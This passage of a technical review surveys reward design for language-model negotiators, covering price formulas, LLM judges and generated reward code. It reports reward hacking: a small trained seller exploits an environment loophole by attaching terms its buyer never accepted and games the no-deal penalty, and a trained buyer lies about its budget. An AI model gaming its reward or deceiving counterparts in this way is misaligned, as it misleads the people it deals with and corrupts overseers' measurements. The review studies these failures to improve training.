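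Suppose the lamp costs the seller $30 and the buyer can pay at most $25. A seller that follows the protocol scores 1.5 whether it walks away or sells for $24 and loses $6, so GRPO gets no signal that walking away is better.

Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then trained the models with GRPO against GPT-4.1, using the reward above. The first two rows of the table show results against GPT-4.1, and the last shows results against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training.

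| Measure | Original model | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: deal rate where a good deal exists | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B buyer: share of the surplus in closed deals | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B seller: sales below cost where no good deal exists | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation made most of the models more selective. GRPO then brought the deal rate back up, while the share of the surplus fell back to roughly where it started. The 8B seller also began to sell below cost again, more often than before any training. Bergemann and colleagues blame both problems on the reward, which can add to the score for closing a deal but never for walking away.

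This explanation is convincing for the sales below cost, although the flaw doesn't always cause harm, since the 14B seller made almost no such sales at any stage. It is only partly convincing for the lost surplus. GRPO did improve the quantity in the formula for the 14B seller, which afterward closed 99% of its deals and kept 40% of the surplus, an average of 0.40 per negotiation. After imitation, it closed 49%, so its average would have been only 0.34 even if it had kept 68% of the surplus, the highest share reported for fine-tuned sellers in any price bracket.

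But according to the reported figures, the 8B buyer closed about 70% of deals both before and after GRPO while its share halved, so a preference for closing deals can't explain the drop. Liu and colleagues' reward also gives nothing for walking away, and their buyer's share rose to 0.84. The two studies used different models, partners and starting points, which probably explains some of the lost surplus.

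Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation value, which is what Liu and colleagues' −1 provides. They also suggest training the model to respect its limits before rewarding it for surplus, and using several different opponents.

### A seller rewarded with the value of its contract

In Tabacof and Joglekar's formula, the contract's value to the seller makes up almost all of the reward. The seller's worst possible contract, agreed in the twelfth round, scores −0.05 because the length penalty has reached its maximum by then. Failing to agree by the twelfth round scores −0.35. Tabacof and Joglekar chose these constants before any training and never tuned them.

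The researchers trained four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open model, as sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested each seller in the same 1,152 negotiations against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They first trained all four sizes for 104 steps at the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. In separate runs of up to 64 steps, they tripled the rate and tested the sellers after step 56. The scores below exclude the small penalties for format and length.

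| Parameters | Untrained | Shared rate, 104 steps | Triple rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the shared rate, larger models gained more, and the smallest gained nothing measurable. At the higher rate, even the smallest improved, so its first result reflected the training settings as well as its size. The pattern across sizes is hard to interpret because each model trained only once per setting, the two smallest have a different architecture, and the larger ones used more computation. The trained 12B model scored higher as a seller than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504), but the untrained 12B model already matched them.

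The formula rewards the seller as much for taking value from the buyer as for finding a trade that helps both, and much of the improvement came from taking value from the buyer. On scenarios that both the trained and untrained versions closed, the buyer's loss equalled 88% of the seller's gain for the 12B seller trained at the shared rate and 93% for the 31B seller. At the triple rate, the figures were 55% and 48%, and the two parties' combined utility rose.

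The larger sellers also opened negotiations differently after training. At the triple rate, the 31B seller named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training, with about six terms on average. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether these openings caused the gains. They didn't test a scripted seller that always makes the same opening proposal, which would have shown how much of the score requires any conversational skill.

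Some researchers chose not to reward individual turns because doing so requires either a judge or a rule about concessions. In their view, both would build in assumptions about strategy, which the policy should learn for itself. For example, a rule that rewards small concessions would penalize a seller for giving way completely on delivery to get a much better price. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* supports their case. Its seller has a limited number of messages to divide among several buyers with hidden budgets, and its reward consists of the surplus from the final sale and a penalty for going below cost. The trained seller learned to probe for buyers with higher budgets, although the reward has no term for probing.

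This choice weakens credit assignment, because up to 12 messages from the seller share one reward. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that rewards for individual turns might change their results for small models.

### Gains from a partner's or an environment's mistakes

A formula can correctly value a deal that happened only because of an error. If Liu and colleagues' seller accepted $10 for the cologne that cost it $23.24, the buyer's reward would be 46 / 32.76, or 1.40, clipped to the maximum of 1. Training would then reinforce any wording that confuses the seller. GPT-4.1 made this kind of error in Bergemann and colleagues' tests, selling below cost in 2.3% of the negotiations where no good deal existed.

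Liu and colleagues' rule against below-cost replies prevents this, but it doesn't stop a seller from revealing its lowest price or giving in to a bluff. A buyer can still learn to exploit those behaviors, which may be specific to one model.

The clearest example is the 2.3B seller that Tabacof and Joglekar trained at ten times the shared learning rate, which improved mainly against one model family. Its overall score rose by 0.050 over the untrained model, with a gain of 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and no measurable gain against Claude Sonnet 5. The seller had learned to refuse concessions, and in the negotiations that failed it repeated the same refusal through all twelve rounds. Its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 87.6%, but the average value of its closed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.582, which more than made up for the −0.3 penalty for each failed negotiation. With these figures, the no-deal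 score would have to be about −1.1 to cancel the seller's gain from refusing.

Its writing deteriorated too. In 91.6% of its turns, a fragment of the code for its formal move leaked into the message the buyer read. More than half of its turns began with "I appreciate", and it sent 131 unfilled placeholders, such as a bracketed instruction to mention its specialty. The formula includes a format penalty of 0.05 for a full failure, but only 2.8% of its turns failed to parse, so the penalty averaged about 0.0014 per negotiation.

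This seller also seems to have found a loophole in the training environment. During training, a seller could attach terms to its acceptance, and the environment applied them before closing the deal, even if the buyer had never offered them. The formula valued the resulting contracts correctly, but the buyer hadn't agreed to them. The test environment ignored added terms, but 56% of this seller's closing acceptances in the tests contained them, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers.

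Measuring how far a trained model has drifted from the original, a common safeguard, wouldn't have singled out the 2.3B seller. Its drift measured 0.313, and it failed three of the four checks that Tabacof and Joglekar had fixed in advance, which covered the deal rate, format errors, the length of negotiations and a reading of sample transcripts. The 31B seller trained at the triple rate had drifted further, to 0.437, but passed all four checks.

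The test program needs checking as well. An early version deleted the seller's prose before the buyer saw it and gave the seller half as many rounds as in training, among other faults. Correcting these faults changed some scores by up to about 0.4, several times the largest gain from training.

### What the formulas leave out

Some formulas fail to count terms that negotiators agree on. In Bergemann and colleagues' environment, the prompt encourages negotiators to discuss bonuses and bundles, and an offer can include a side offer. The utility counts only the price, so a seller can promise a free warranty without lowering its score. Tabacof and Joglekar found a similar gap in their contracts. Sellers sometimes wrote a term under a name that the program didn't recognise, such as "delivery_day" instead of "delivery", so the term became part of the contract but didn't affect the score. At least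 one such term appeared in 55% of deals for the seller with the leaking code, and in between 27% and 44% of deals for each of the other sellers.

Researchers can fill these gaps by recording the missing items and assigning them values, as long as someone has thought of the items in advance. They also need the private figures. Liu and colleagues' reward divides by a difference that includes the seller's cost, so a real buyer, who wouldn't know that cost, couldn't compute the reward for its own past purchases.

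Conduct is harder to put into a formula. The trained buyer got the cologne for $30 after telling the seller it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. A formula could subtract points for a lie, but only if something else detected it first. The environment contains the budget, but a program that reads only prices and formal moves can't detect that the buyer made a claim about it. Nor can it detect a threat, an insult or a remark that would make a supplier unwilling to deal with the firm again.

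## A language model that judges the whole negotiation

A judge can score conduct that a price formula leaves out, as long as that conduct appears in the text the judge receives. Kwon and colleagues proposed this kind of reward in 2023 and tested it with GPT-3. Because GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, its error rates are a poor guide to what a judge can do today, but later judges work in much the same way.

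### Turning a client's wish into a 0 or a 1

The judge's prompt has four parts. In Kwon and colleagues' example, the client wants a versatile negotiator. The policy, named Alice, divides books, hats and balls with a partner named Bob.

1. The task: Alice and Bob are negotiating how to split the items.
2. The client's wish, in the form of an example: Alice asks for a book and a hat, then changes her request to a book and a ball. The client's verdict is that she is versatile, because she made different proposals.
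3. The new negotiation, which a program writes out as text: Alice asks for a book and a hat, Bob asks for the hat, and Alice repeats her request. The text ends with each side's points.
4. The question: is Alice a versatile negotiator?

GPT-3 answers no. A second program searches the answer for "yes" or "no" and converts it into a 1 or a 0, which replaces the points the game would normally award. If the program finds neither word, training skips that negotiation. Only the third part of the prompt changes during training, so the client has to describe the wish just once.

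### Four negotiating styles

Alice is a small network that was trained first to imitate human negotiations from Deal or No Deal and then by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, Bob. The two exchange formal moves such as "propose", "insist" and "agree" for up to 100 steps. GPT-3 therefore judged lists of offers and didn't have to assess their wording.

The researchers defined four styles exactly, which gave them a true reward to check GPT-3's answers against. For each style, they gave GPT-3 three example negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation, but not the definition. The last three columns describe the agents trained on GPT-3's answers.

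| Style | Definition | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's messages that were unique | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | +0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | +2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | +1.36 | 52% | 82% |

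For comparison, the researchers trained a small supervised network on the same three examples and used its predictions as the reward. They also trained agents on the true reward. The figures are averages over the four styles.

| Source of the reward | Correct labels | Trained agents' negotiations that fit the style |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| True reward | n/a | 0.84 |

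GPT-3's labels were almost as useful as the true reward. Agents trained on the true reward scored below 1, partly because the competitive ones ended more negotiations without a deal, which left neither side with more points.

The supervised network was a weak baseline. It had three examples, no prior knowledge and no access to the explanations, and it needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3. The styles were also easy to judge. To recognise a push-over or a competitive negotiator, GPT-3 only had to compare two point totals at the end of the text. Each style could be defined in a line or two of code. This made it possible to check the labels, but the experiment only tested whether a judge can recover a simple rule, so it doesn't show whether one can assess something that nobody knows how to formalise.

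A correct style label also doesn't mean the deal is good. In one sample negotiation, Alice, who is stubborn, repeatedly asks for the hat and one ball, then for the hat alone. Bob wants the hat too, and both end with nothing. The negotiation fits the definition of stubborn, so the correct reward is 1. A mother who wants a stubborn agent to negotiate her salary presumably also wants a good salary, but this reward doesn't account for that.

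### Why the explanations mattered

An example without an explanation is compatible with many rules. Kwon and colleagues show this most clearly in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the policy accepts or rejects it. Suppose a client approves of rejecting $0.22 out of $10. The client might want to reject anything below 5%, below 30% or below half. The prompt includes the explanation that $0.22 is less than $3, which identifies the threshold as 30%.

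GPT-3 and the supervised network labelled about equally well when given ten unexplained examples. GPT-3 stayed accurate with a single example and its explanation. Without the explanation, its labelling accuracy fell by an average of 32 percentage points and the trained agents' accuracy by 29.

The researchers found a similar pattern for the stubborn style in Deal or No Deal. GPT-3 labelled 97% of negotiations correctly with the original prompt, 91% when they replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, and 93% when they changed the example negotiations. Changing or removing the explanations lowered accuracy to 79%.

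The explanations nearly state the rule. "$0.22 is less than $3" contains the client's threshold, and "she suggested different proposals" is almost the definition of versatile. So GPT-3 was mostly applying criteria that someone had already put into words. This is still useful, because most clients can write a short explanation more easily than a reward function. But a client who can't explain why one negotiation was better than another will probably get less reliable judgments.

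Some objectives need no examples because they have standard names. In matrix games, where two players each choose one of two actions, the researchers asked GPT-3 which outcomes met a named objective, such as highest total welfare or equal rewards. It answered 61% of these questions correctly, compared with 19% when the prompt named no objective. Accuracy mostly fell when they rearranged the payoffs of the games, perhaps because GPT-3 had memorised the usual versions.

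### Ten people and their own definitions

Kwon and colleagues also tested negotiating styles that they had not defined. Ten people each named a style, such as polite, considerate or ambitious. Each person picked three negotiations from a list of ten, marked whether Alice showed the style and explained why. The researchers trained one agent with those answers and another with the answers reversed. Participants then rated how well each agent fit the style on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the first agent 3.72 and the second 1.56.

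The gap is large for such a small study, but the comparison is with an agent trained to do the opposite, which is easy to beat. An agent with no style training might have scored 3. The result shows that a client's examples move the policy toward the intended style, but not how much they improve on ordinary training.

### When nearly every answer is the same

Versatile was the only style that GPT-3 labelled no better than the supervised network did. About 70% of Alice's negotiations during training were not versatile, and the supervised network gave that label 96% of the time. A judge that always gave that label would have been right about 70% of the time, but the policy would have learned nothing from it. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels almost never repeated themselves, and they did much better than agents trained on the supervised network's labels.

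Kwon and colleagues used an older algorithm, but the problem is easy to quantify for GRPO. As in the lamp example, the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. If the answers are independent and 30% of them are yes, this happens in about 6% of groups of eight. If 4% are yes, it happens in 72%. The figure is also 72% when 96% are yes, so the policy learns little from a yes/no reward once it nearly always succeeds.

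The judge's mistakes also do more harm when one answer is rare. A single yes in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size. If that yes is wrong, the judge's error produces the strongest update to the policy.

Kwon and colleagues' results with GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3, show that labelling accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the trained agents perform. GPT-2's labels were 15 percentage points less accurate than GPT-3's, which puts their accuracy at about 0.75, far above the supervised network's 0.50. But the agents trained on GPT-2's labels were 49 points less accurate than GPT-3's agents, at about 0.31, no better than those trained with the supervised network.

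As one remedy, Kwon and colleagues suggest using the probability that the judge assigns to each word. A 0.9 probability of "yes" would then earn a higher reward than a probability of 0.6. This separates negotiations that now get the same label. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if all eight scores lie between 0.90 and 0.92, it magnifies the differences whether or not they are meaningful.

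### Scoring a written agreement from 0 to 5

The other obvious remedy is a wider scale. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from 0 to 5 for negotiations conducted in ordinary prose. The policy has to agree with its partner on what to do about a moral dilemma, rather than bargain for its own gain. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison.

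Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas, ranging from hospital triage to a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. In each negotiation, the two sides have opposing priorities from a list of 25 pairs, such as the lowest cost against the best tools. The policy is Qwen3-14B, and the partner model is a frozen copy of the current policy. To save memory, each side receives only the two most recent turns when it writes.

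After every round, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the two sides have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, the policy writes a final text that describes and justifies the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores that text. If they haven't agreed after seven rounds, the reward is 0.

The scoring criterion is "collective agency", an objective from the researchers' earlier work. It combines knowledge, benevolence, power (the ability to carry out intentions) and vitality (the ability to adapt and last). A plan must clearly advance all four to score a 5, and a 3 means its effect is mixed or unclear. As in SOTOPIA, no formula defines the true utility.

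GRPO compares eight negotiations over the same dilemma with the same priorities. The update uses only the dialogue's tokens and leaves out the final text's, because the aim is to improve the negotiating rather than the summary. The policy writes its final texts with very little randomness, so differences in score come mainly from the dialogues.

During training, the average score on held-out dilemmas rose from about 3.6 to 4.7. The lowest score in each group rose much more, from 1.6 to 3.9, so the policy mainly learned to avoid poor negotiations. The agreement rate rose from 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

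In the final tests, GPT-5.2 compared pairs of final texts on 100 new dilemmas. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The "single-agent" model is a version of Qwen3-14B that they trained for collective agency on open-ended questions, without any negotiation.

| Comparison | Wins on collective agency | Wins on resolving the conflict |
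|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| Single-agent against original | 58.0% | 41.8% |

These figures are for answers sampled with some randomness. When each model always picked its most likely next word, the negotiation-trained model beat the original at resolving the conflict in 57.1% of comparisons. The standard deviation over three runs was 9.8 points, so that advantage is uncertain.

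The last row of the table shows that the single-agent model got better at the objective it trained on and worse at settling disagreements. Its plans served the stated values but were often impractical. A high collective-agency score is therefore not enough to show that a model negotiates well.

Negotiation training seems to fix this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The single-agent model trained on different questions, scored its own answers and was penalized for drifting from the original model. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the parts of their method separately. A model that answered the same dilemmas for the same judge without dialogue would have been a better baseline.

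### An impasse scores below a coercive agreement

A score of 1 on the judge's scale means that the plan reduces people's agency, for instance by coercion, while failing to agree earns 0. Under these rules, two sides that honestly fail to agree score lower than two that settle on a coercive plan. In practice, GPT-4o-mini almost never gave a successful negotiation less than 3, but the zero for failing to agree also affects ordinary agreements.

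Suppose eight negotiations over one dilemma score 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The last column of the table shows what would happen if one of the negotiations that scored 4 had failed instead.

| Score | Advantage if all eight agree | Advantage if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.13 | +0.80 |
| 4 | −0.38 | +0.16 |
| 3 | −1.89 | −0.48 |
| 0 (no agreement) | n/a | −2.40 |

One failure in a group makes training encourage middling agreements, here those that score 4, that it would otherwise discourage. The harsh no-deal scores in the lamp example had the same effect. The effect is limited here because only about 3% of training negotiations failed, so at most a quarter of the groups contained a failure.

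Anantaprayoon and colleagues are also concerned that the policy may reach agreement in fewer rounds because it compromises too early, rather than because it resolves conflicts more efficiently. The reward doesn't include the number of rounds, but a quick compromise removes the risk of a zero.

The wider scale didn't solve the problem of identical scores either. About 25% of training negotiations had an advantage of exactly zero because all eight negotiations in their group got the same score. Most agreements scored 4 or 5, so the judge used only a small part of its scale.

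### One score for every turn

Like any other terminal reward, a judge's single score doesn't separate the good messages from the bad ones. If Alice makes five different proposals and then repeats one, the judge correctly labels the negotiation "not versatile", but the label penalizes all six proposals. Over many negotiations this error partly averages out, because the five good proposals also appear in negotiations labelled "versatile". But the policy needs more negotiations to learn that the repeated proposal was the problem.

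Anantaprayoon and colleagues name this as a limitation, but it can't have hurt their results much. Their negotiations last about two rounds, so each score covers about two messages from the policy. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a seller who sends twelve messages.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, compared whole-conversation scores with per-turn scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to negotiate over debts, using 8,000 recorded negotiations between language models. Qwen3.5-Plus was the judge. In the final stage of training, they tried three rewards and tested each resulting policy on 20 new scenarios. Utility here is the percentage of the possible savings that the policy obtains, with 0 for a failed negotiation.

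| Reward in the final stage | Utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula based on concessions and agreement | 54.5 | 34.5 |
| One judge score, copied to every turn | 69.7 | 33.9 |
| A separate judge score for each turn | 72.2 | 37.5 |

Scoring turns separately averaged 2.5 points higher than copying one score, but with 20 scenarios and this much variation, each average has a standard error of about 8 points. The experiment can't show that separate scoring is better, or that copying one score does no harm.

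The gap was wider in an earlier stage, where Long and colleagues used the scores to choose messages for the policy to imitate. Separate scores led to a utility of 61.6 and copied scores to 49.6. A likely reason is that copied scores keep or drop a whole negotiation at once, so the policy also imitates the weak messages in a good negotiation. Even this 12-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error. Scoring each turn separately is also harder because the judge has to estimate what each message contributed, and later work has a language model do this as a separate task.

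### What the final text leaves out

Two lamp sales could end with the summary "The buyer pays $36 and collects the lamp today." In one, the buyer pointed out a scratch, while in the other, the buyer threatened to post false reviews. A judge that receives only the summary has to give them the same score.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues say their scoring judge receives the full dialogue, but the prompt they print contains only the dilemma, the two priorities and the final text. The judge therefore scores the final text without the messages that led to it, and the update trains those messages but not the final text. If a threat leads to a plan that reads well, training makes the threat more likely.

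This problem arises in one of the 25 pairs, where one side has instructions to secretly steer the outcome towards a third party whom the dilemma doesn't mention. The scoring judge sees those instructions but not what the side did to carry them out.

The check for agreement offers some protection because it is instructed to reject an agreement in which one side gave in unwillingly. But it is given only the latest exchange, so it would miss a threat made two rounds earlier if the threatened side now sounds content.

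Leaving the final text out of the update has the advantage that the policy can't directly learn to write more flattering summaries. But the policy can still learn to fill the dialogue with phrases that later end up in the summary. In the sample dialogue, both sides praise each other's "synthesis" and talk about "agency", two words that feature heavily in the scoring instructions. Their own prompts also tell them to pursue collective agency, so this vocabulary may not be a result of training.

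A judge that reads the full transcript can see a threat, but to penalise it, the designer has to ask about conduct as well as goal achievement. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) gives its judge the scenario, the character's goal and every message from a SOTOPIA negotiation, and has it rate goal achievement from 0 to 10. If the goal was a low price and a threat secured one, a high rating is correct.

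### Two judges, different scores

Anantaprayoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 successful negotiations using the same instructions given to GPT-4o-mini. The two judges gave the same score in 28% of cases and came within one point in 82%, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.24. When GPT-5.2 scored the same texts again, it repeated its score 91% of the time, so random variation in its scoring explains little of the disagreement.

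The researchers reply that GRPO needs only the order of the scores to be right, and that the two judges agree on the order. GPT-5.2's scores averaged 3.22 for negotiations that GPT-4o-mini scored 3, 3.42 for those it scored 4, and 3.58 for those it scored 5. But these averages are taken over different dilemmas, and GRPO depends on the order of individual negotiations over the same dilemma. The low correlation suggests that the judges would often disagree about that order. The correlation may exaggerate their disagreement, since GPT-4o-mini gave 80 of the 100 negotiations a 4 or a 5, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Having both judges score several complete groups of eight negotiations would show how often they disagree about the order.

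The policy did improve by GPT-5.2's standards, so GPT-4o-mini's scores must have contained some signal that the two judges share. But GPT-5.2's verdicts are also flawed. In the therapist dilemma, it criticised the original model for promising to ensure the prisoner's exoneration while leaving too much to the client. Yet the trained model's plan, which it preferred, also depends on the client choosing to come forward and also claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated".

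## A language model that writes the reward as program code

A language model can write a reward program once, before training starts, so that a judge doesn't have to read every negotiation. Running the program on each negotiation takes almost no compute.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language negotiator on reward code that a language model wrote. Liu and colleagues wrote their own reward formulas, as did Tabacof and Joglekar, while Anantaprayoon and colleagues used a judge. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that language models will make hand-written rewards obsolete for groups of agents, but they acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are still limited. The evidence on generated reward code comes from simulated robots, a health charity's phone calls, a cooking game, and the training of language models on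 tasks such as mathematics and translation.

### How Eureka and Text2Reward search for a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set out the loop that most later work builds on. They gave GPT-4 a short description of a robot's task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the robot's state and actions. The loop then had five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Each returns a total and the components that make it up.
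2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each program that runs.
3. A fitness function, the researchers' own measure of success, scores each trained policy. For many tasks it only records whether the robot succeeded.
4. A script summarises how training went with the best program, listing the fitness score and the value of each component at intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives that program and summary and writes 16 new versions.

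One search had five rounds, or 80 programs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

The component values help GPT-4 revise the code. In one sample, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first program summed a term for orientation and a term for the distance between the fingertips and the object. As printed, the distance term grew as the nearest fingertip moved away from the object, which looks like a sign error. Later versions replaced it with a term that grew as the fingertip got closer, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The original distance term was valid code, so checking only that the program ran would not have revealed the apparent error.

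Ma and colleagues compared the generated rewards with ones written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The generated rewards equalled or beat the human ones on 24 of 29 tasks. They report an average normalised improvement of 52% and say the generated rewards did better on 83% of tasks, but 83% of 29 is 24, so that figure apparently includes ties. The human rewards benefited from training settings tuned for them, while the generated rewards benefited from a search through up to 400 programs per task, guided by the same fitness function used to judge the comparison.

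*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses feedback from people. GPT-4 receives the goal, a summary of the simulator written as Python classes, and descriptions of useful functions. An interpreter runs the resulting program and returns any error message to GPT-4. This cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person watches a video of the policy and comments on it without seeing the code. On one cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate of some policies from about zero to nearly 100%. Even without comments, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

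For the lamp buyer, Eureka could use the surplus formula as its fitness function. With Text2Reward, the client would read a few transcripts and might ask that the buyer stop insulting the seller. GPT-4 could add that request to the reward code only if the environment recorded insults.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, removed the need for a human-written fitness function. Their language models derive measures of success from the task description and use them to rank the reward programs. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, but the average generated program fails, so finding a good one takes several runs. Where an environment defines no utility, this approach has the same weakness as using one judge for both training and testing, because a misunderstanding of the client's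 wishes could affect both the reward program and the measure used to rank it.

### RF-Agent searches a tree of programs

Eureka builds each round on the best program from the last one, so it loses any useful idea in a program that scored badly. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the programs in a tree. Each node contains a program, the language model's explanation of its design, its fitness score and a summary of its training. The search picks a node, has the language model write new programs from it, trains a policy on each, and uses the results to update the values of the nodes above.

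To pick a node, the search starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest priority:

priority = scaled value + λ × (√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + self-rating)

The value reflects how well the node's program and its descendants have scored. N is the number of visits to the parent and n is the number of visits to the node, so the square root is larger for nodes the search has rarely tried. The self-rating is the language model's estimate of how likely the program is to produce an expert-level policy. It helps early on, when nearly every program may score close to zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

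Suppose one node has a value of 0.9 after eight visits, and its neighbour has a value of 0.6 after one. Without the self-ratings, their priorities are 1.28 and 1.67 when λ is 0.5, so the search picks the less-visited node. When λ has fallen to 0.1, the priorities are 0.98 and 0.81, so the search returns to the node with the higher value.

The language model then receives one of five instructions: change the program's structure, adjust its weights, borrow parts from high-scoring programs, learn from the revisions that led to this node, or write a program unlike the others in the tree.

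Gao and colleagues tested each method on seven robot tasks, with 80 programs per task. The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 means training on the fitness function alone and 1 means training on the human-written reward. The "six tasks" columns leave out a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. On that task the human-written reward barely improved on the fitness function, so small gains produce scores as high as 10.7.

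| Search | GPT-4o-mini, seven tasks | GPT-4o-mini, six tasks | GPT-4o, seven tasks | GPT-4o, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The tree search helped most with the weaker language model. With GPT-4o, much of the apparent lead comes from the cabinet.

Gao and colleagues name computation as the main limitation, since every program needs its own training run. That is practical in a fast robot simulator, but negotiations are slower because two language models have to write all the messages. Tabacof and Joglekar ran 128 negotiations per training step, so each of their 104-step runs took 13,312 negotiations. A search over 80 programs at that scale would need more than a million, which may be one reason nobody has published such a search.

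Generated reward code may also help less in negotiation than in robotics. When a four-legged robot was trained to run fast, the fitness function alone produced a speed of 0.14, compared with 6.75 for the human-written reward. But Liu and colleagues' buyer learned well from the surplus alone. Generated code is more likely to help in longer negotiations, where credit assignment is harder.

### Programs for parties with conflicting priorities

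A robot task usually has one measure of success, but a client may want several things that conflict. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends weekly health messages to people enrolled in a maternal and child health programme. Health workers phone some of these people to keep them listening. The paper simulates 2,100 people, of whom the workers can call 210 at each of 12 steps. A health worker writes a request, such as giving priority to older people and people with low incomes. Gemini Pro turns the request into reward programs, and a standard planning rule uses a program to decide whom to call.

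The two groups compete for calls, so a program that is best for one may be poor for the other. When the language model also chose the program, it sometimes strongly favoured one group. At other times it passed over a candidate that was better for both groups.

Verma and colleagues therefore have the language model write 20 programs but not choose among them. A simulation scores each program on each part of the request, and a social welfare function, a rule for combining the interests of several parties, picks one based on the scores. The invented scores below illustrate this for a client who wants both a low price and the supplier's goodwill.

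| Program | Price | Goodwill | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The utilitarian function picks program A, which has the highest sum of scores. The Nash function picks program B, which has the highest product, and the egalitarian function picks program C, which has the highest minimum score. The client has to choose a rule but can see what the choice means, whereas a weight inside a generated program is much easier to overlook.

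In one experiment, some requests also asked for minimal change in how benefits were spread across characteristics they didn't mention, such as education. The gain is the summed percentage change for the priority groups. A lower shift means fewer side effects.

| Who picks the program | Request | Gain | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Priorities only | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Language model | Priorities and few side effects | −0.3 | 0.276 |
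| Welfare function | Priorities only | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Welfare function | Priorities and few side effects | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Adding the second wish to the language model's prompt eliminated the gain and barely reduced the side effects. Scoring that wish as a separate objective cut the side effects by about two-thirds without reducing the gain. For a negotiator, this suggests scoring price and conduct separately before choosing a program, rather than asking the language model for a program that balances them.

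Verma and colleagues prove that the scores don't have to be perfect. If every score lies between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen program achieves at least α² of the best available welfare, so α = 0.9 guarantees at least 81%. Scoring programs with their simulation worked better than having a language model rate them from 1 to 5, but both led to better choices than letting the language model pick.

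One planner assigns all the calls in this study, so no one bargains. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained two parties at once but gave them the same goal. In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen for 200 steps, and the team earns 20 points for each soup it delivers. A language model writes a program that gives each cook extra rewards during the game.

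Urgun and Gungor warn of "incentive drift", in which generated rewards lead agents to compete for their own bonuses at the team's expense. For example, a cook who gets a bonus for picking up ingredients might hoard them. To guard against this, they choose programs only by the points from delivered soups. They also measure how unevenly the bonuses fall on the two cooks, and give the result to the language model before it writes the next round of programs. For total bonuses S₁ and S₂, the measure is |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|), so bonuses of 9 and 1 score 0.8.

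Each search had two rounds of four programs. The table shows the average points from soups.

| Kitchen | No bonuses | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The relative gains are largest in the two kitchens where the cooks most need to coordinate their movements or hand things over. But the baseline has no intermediate rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that the language model writes better bonuses than a person would. Urgun and Gungor also didn't run a search that chose programs by their bonuses, which would have shown how much their selection rule helps prevent drift.

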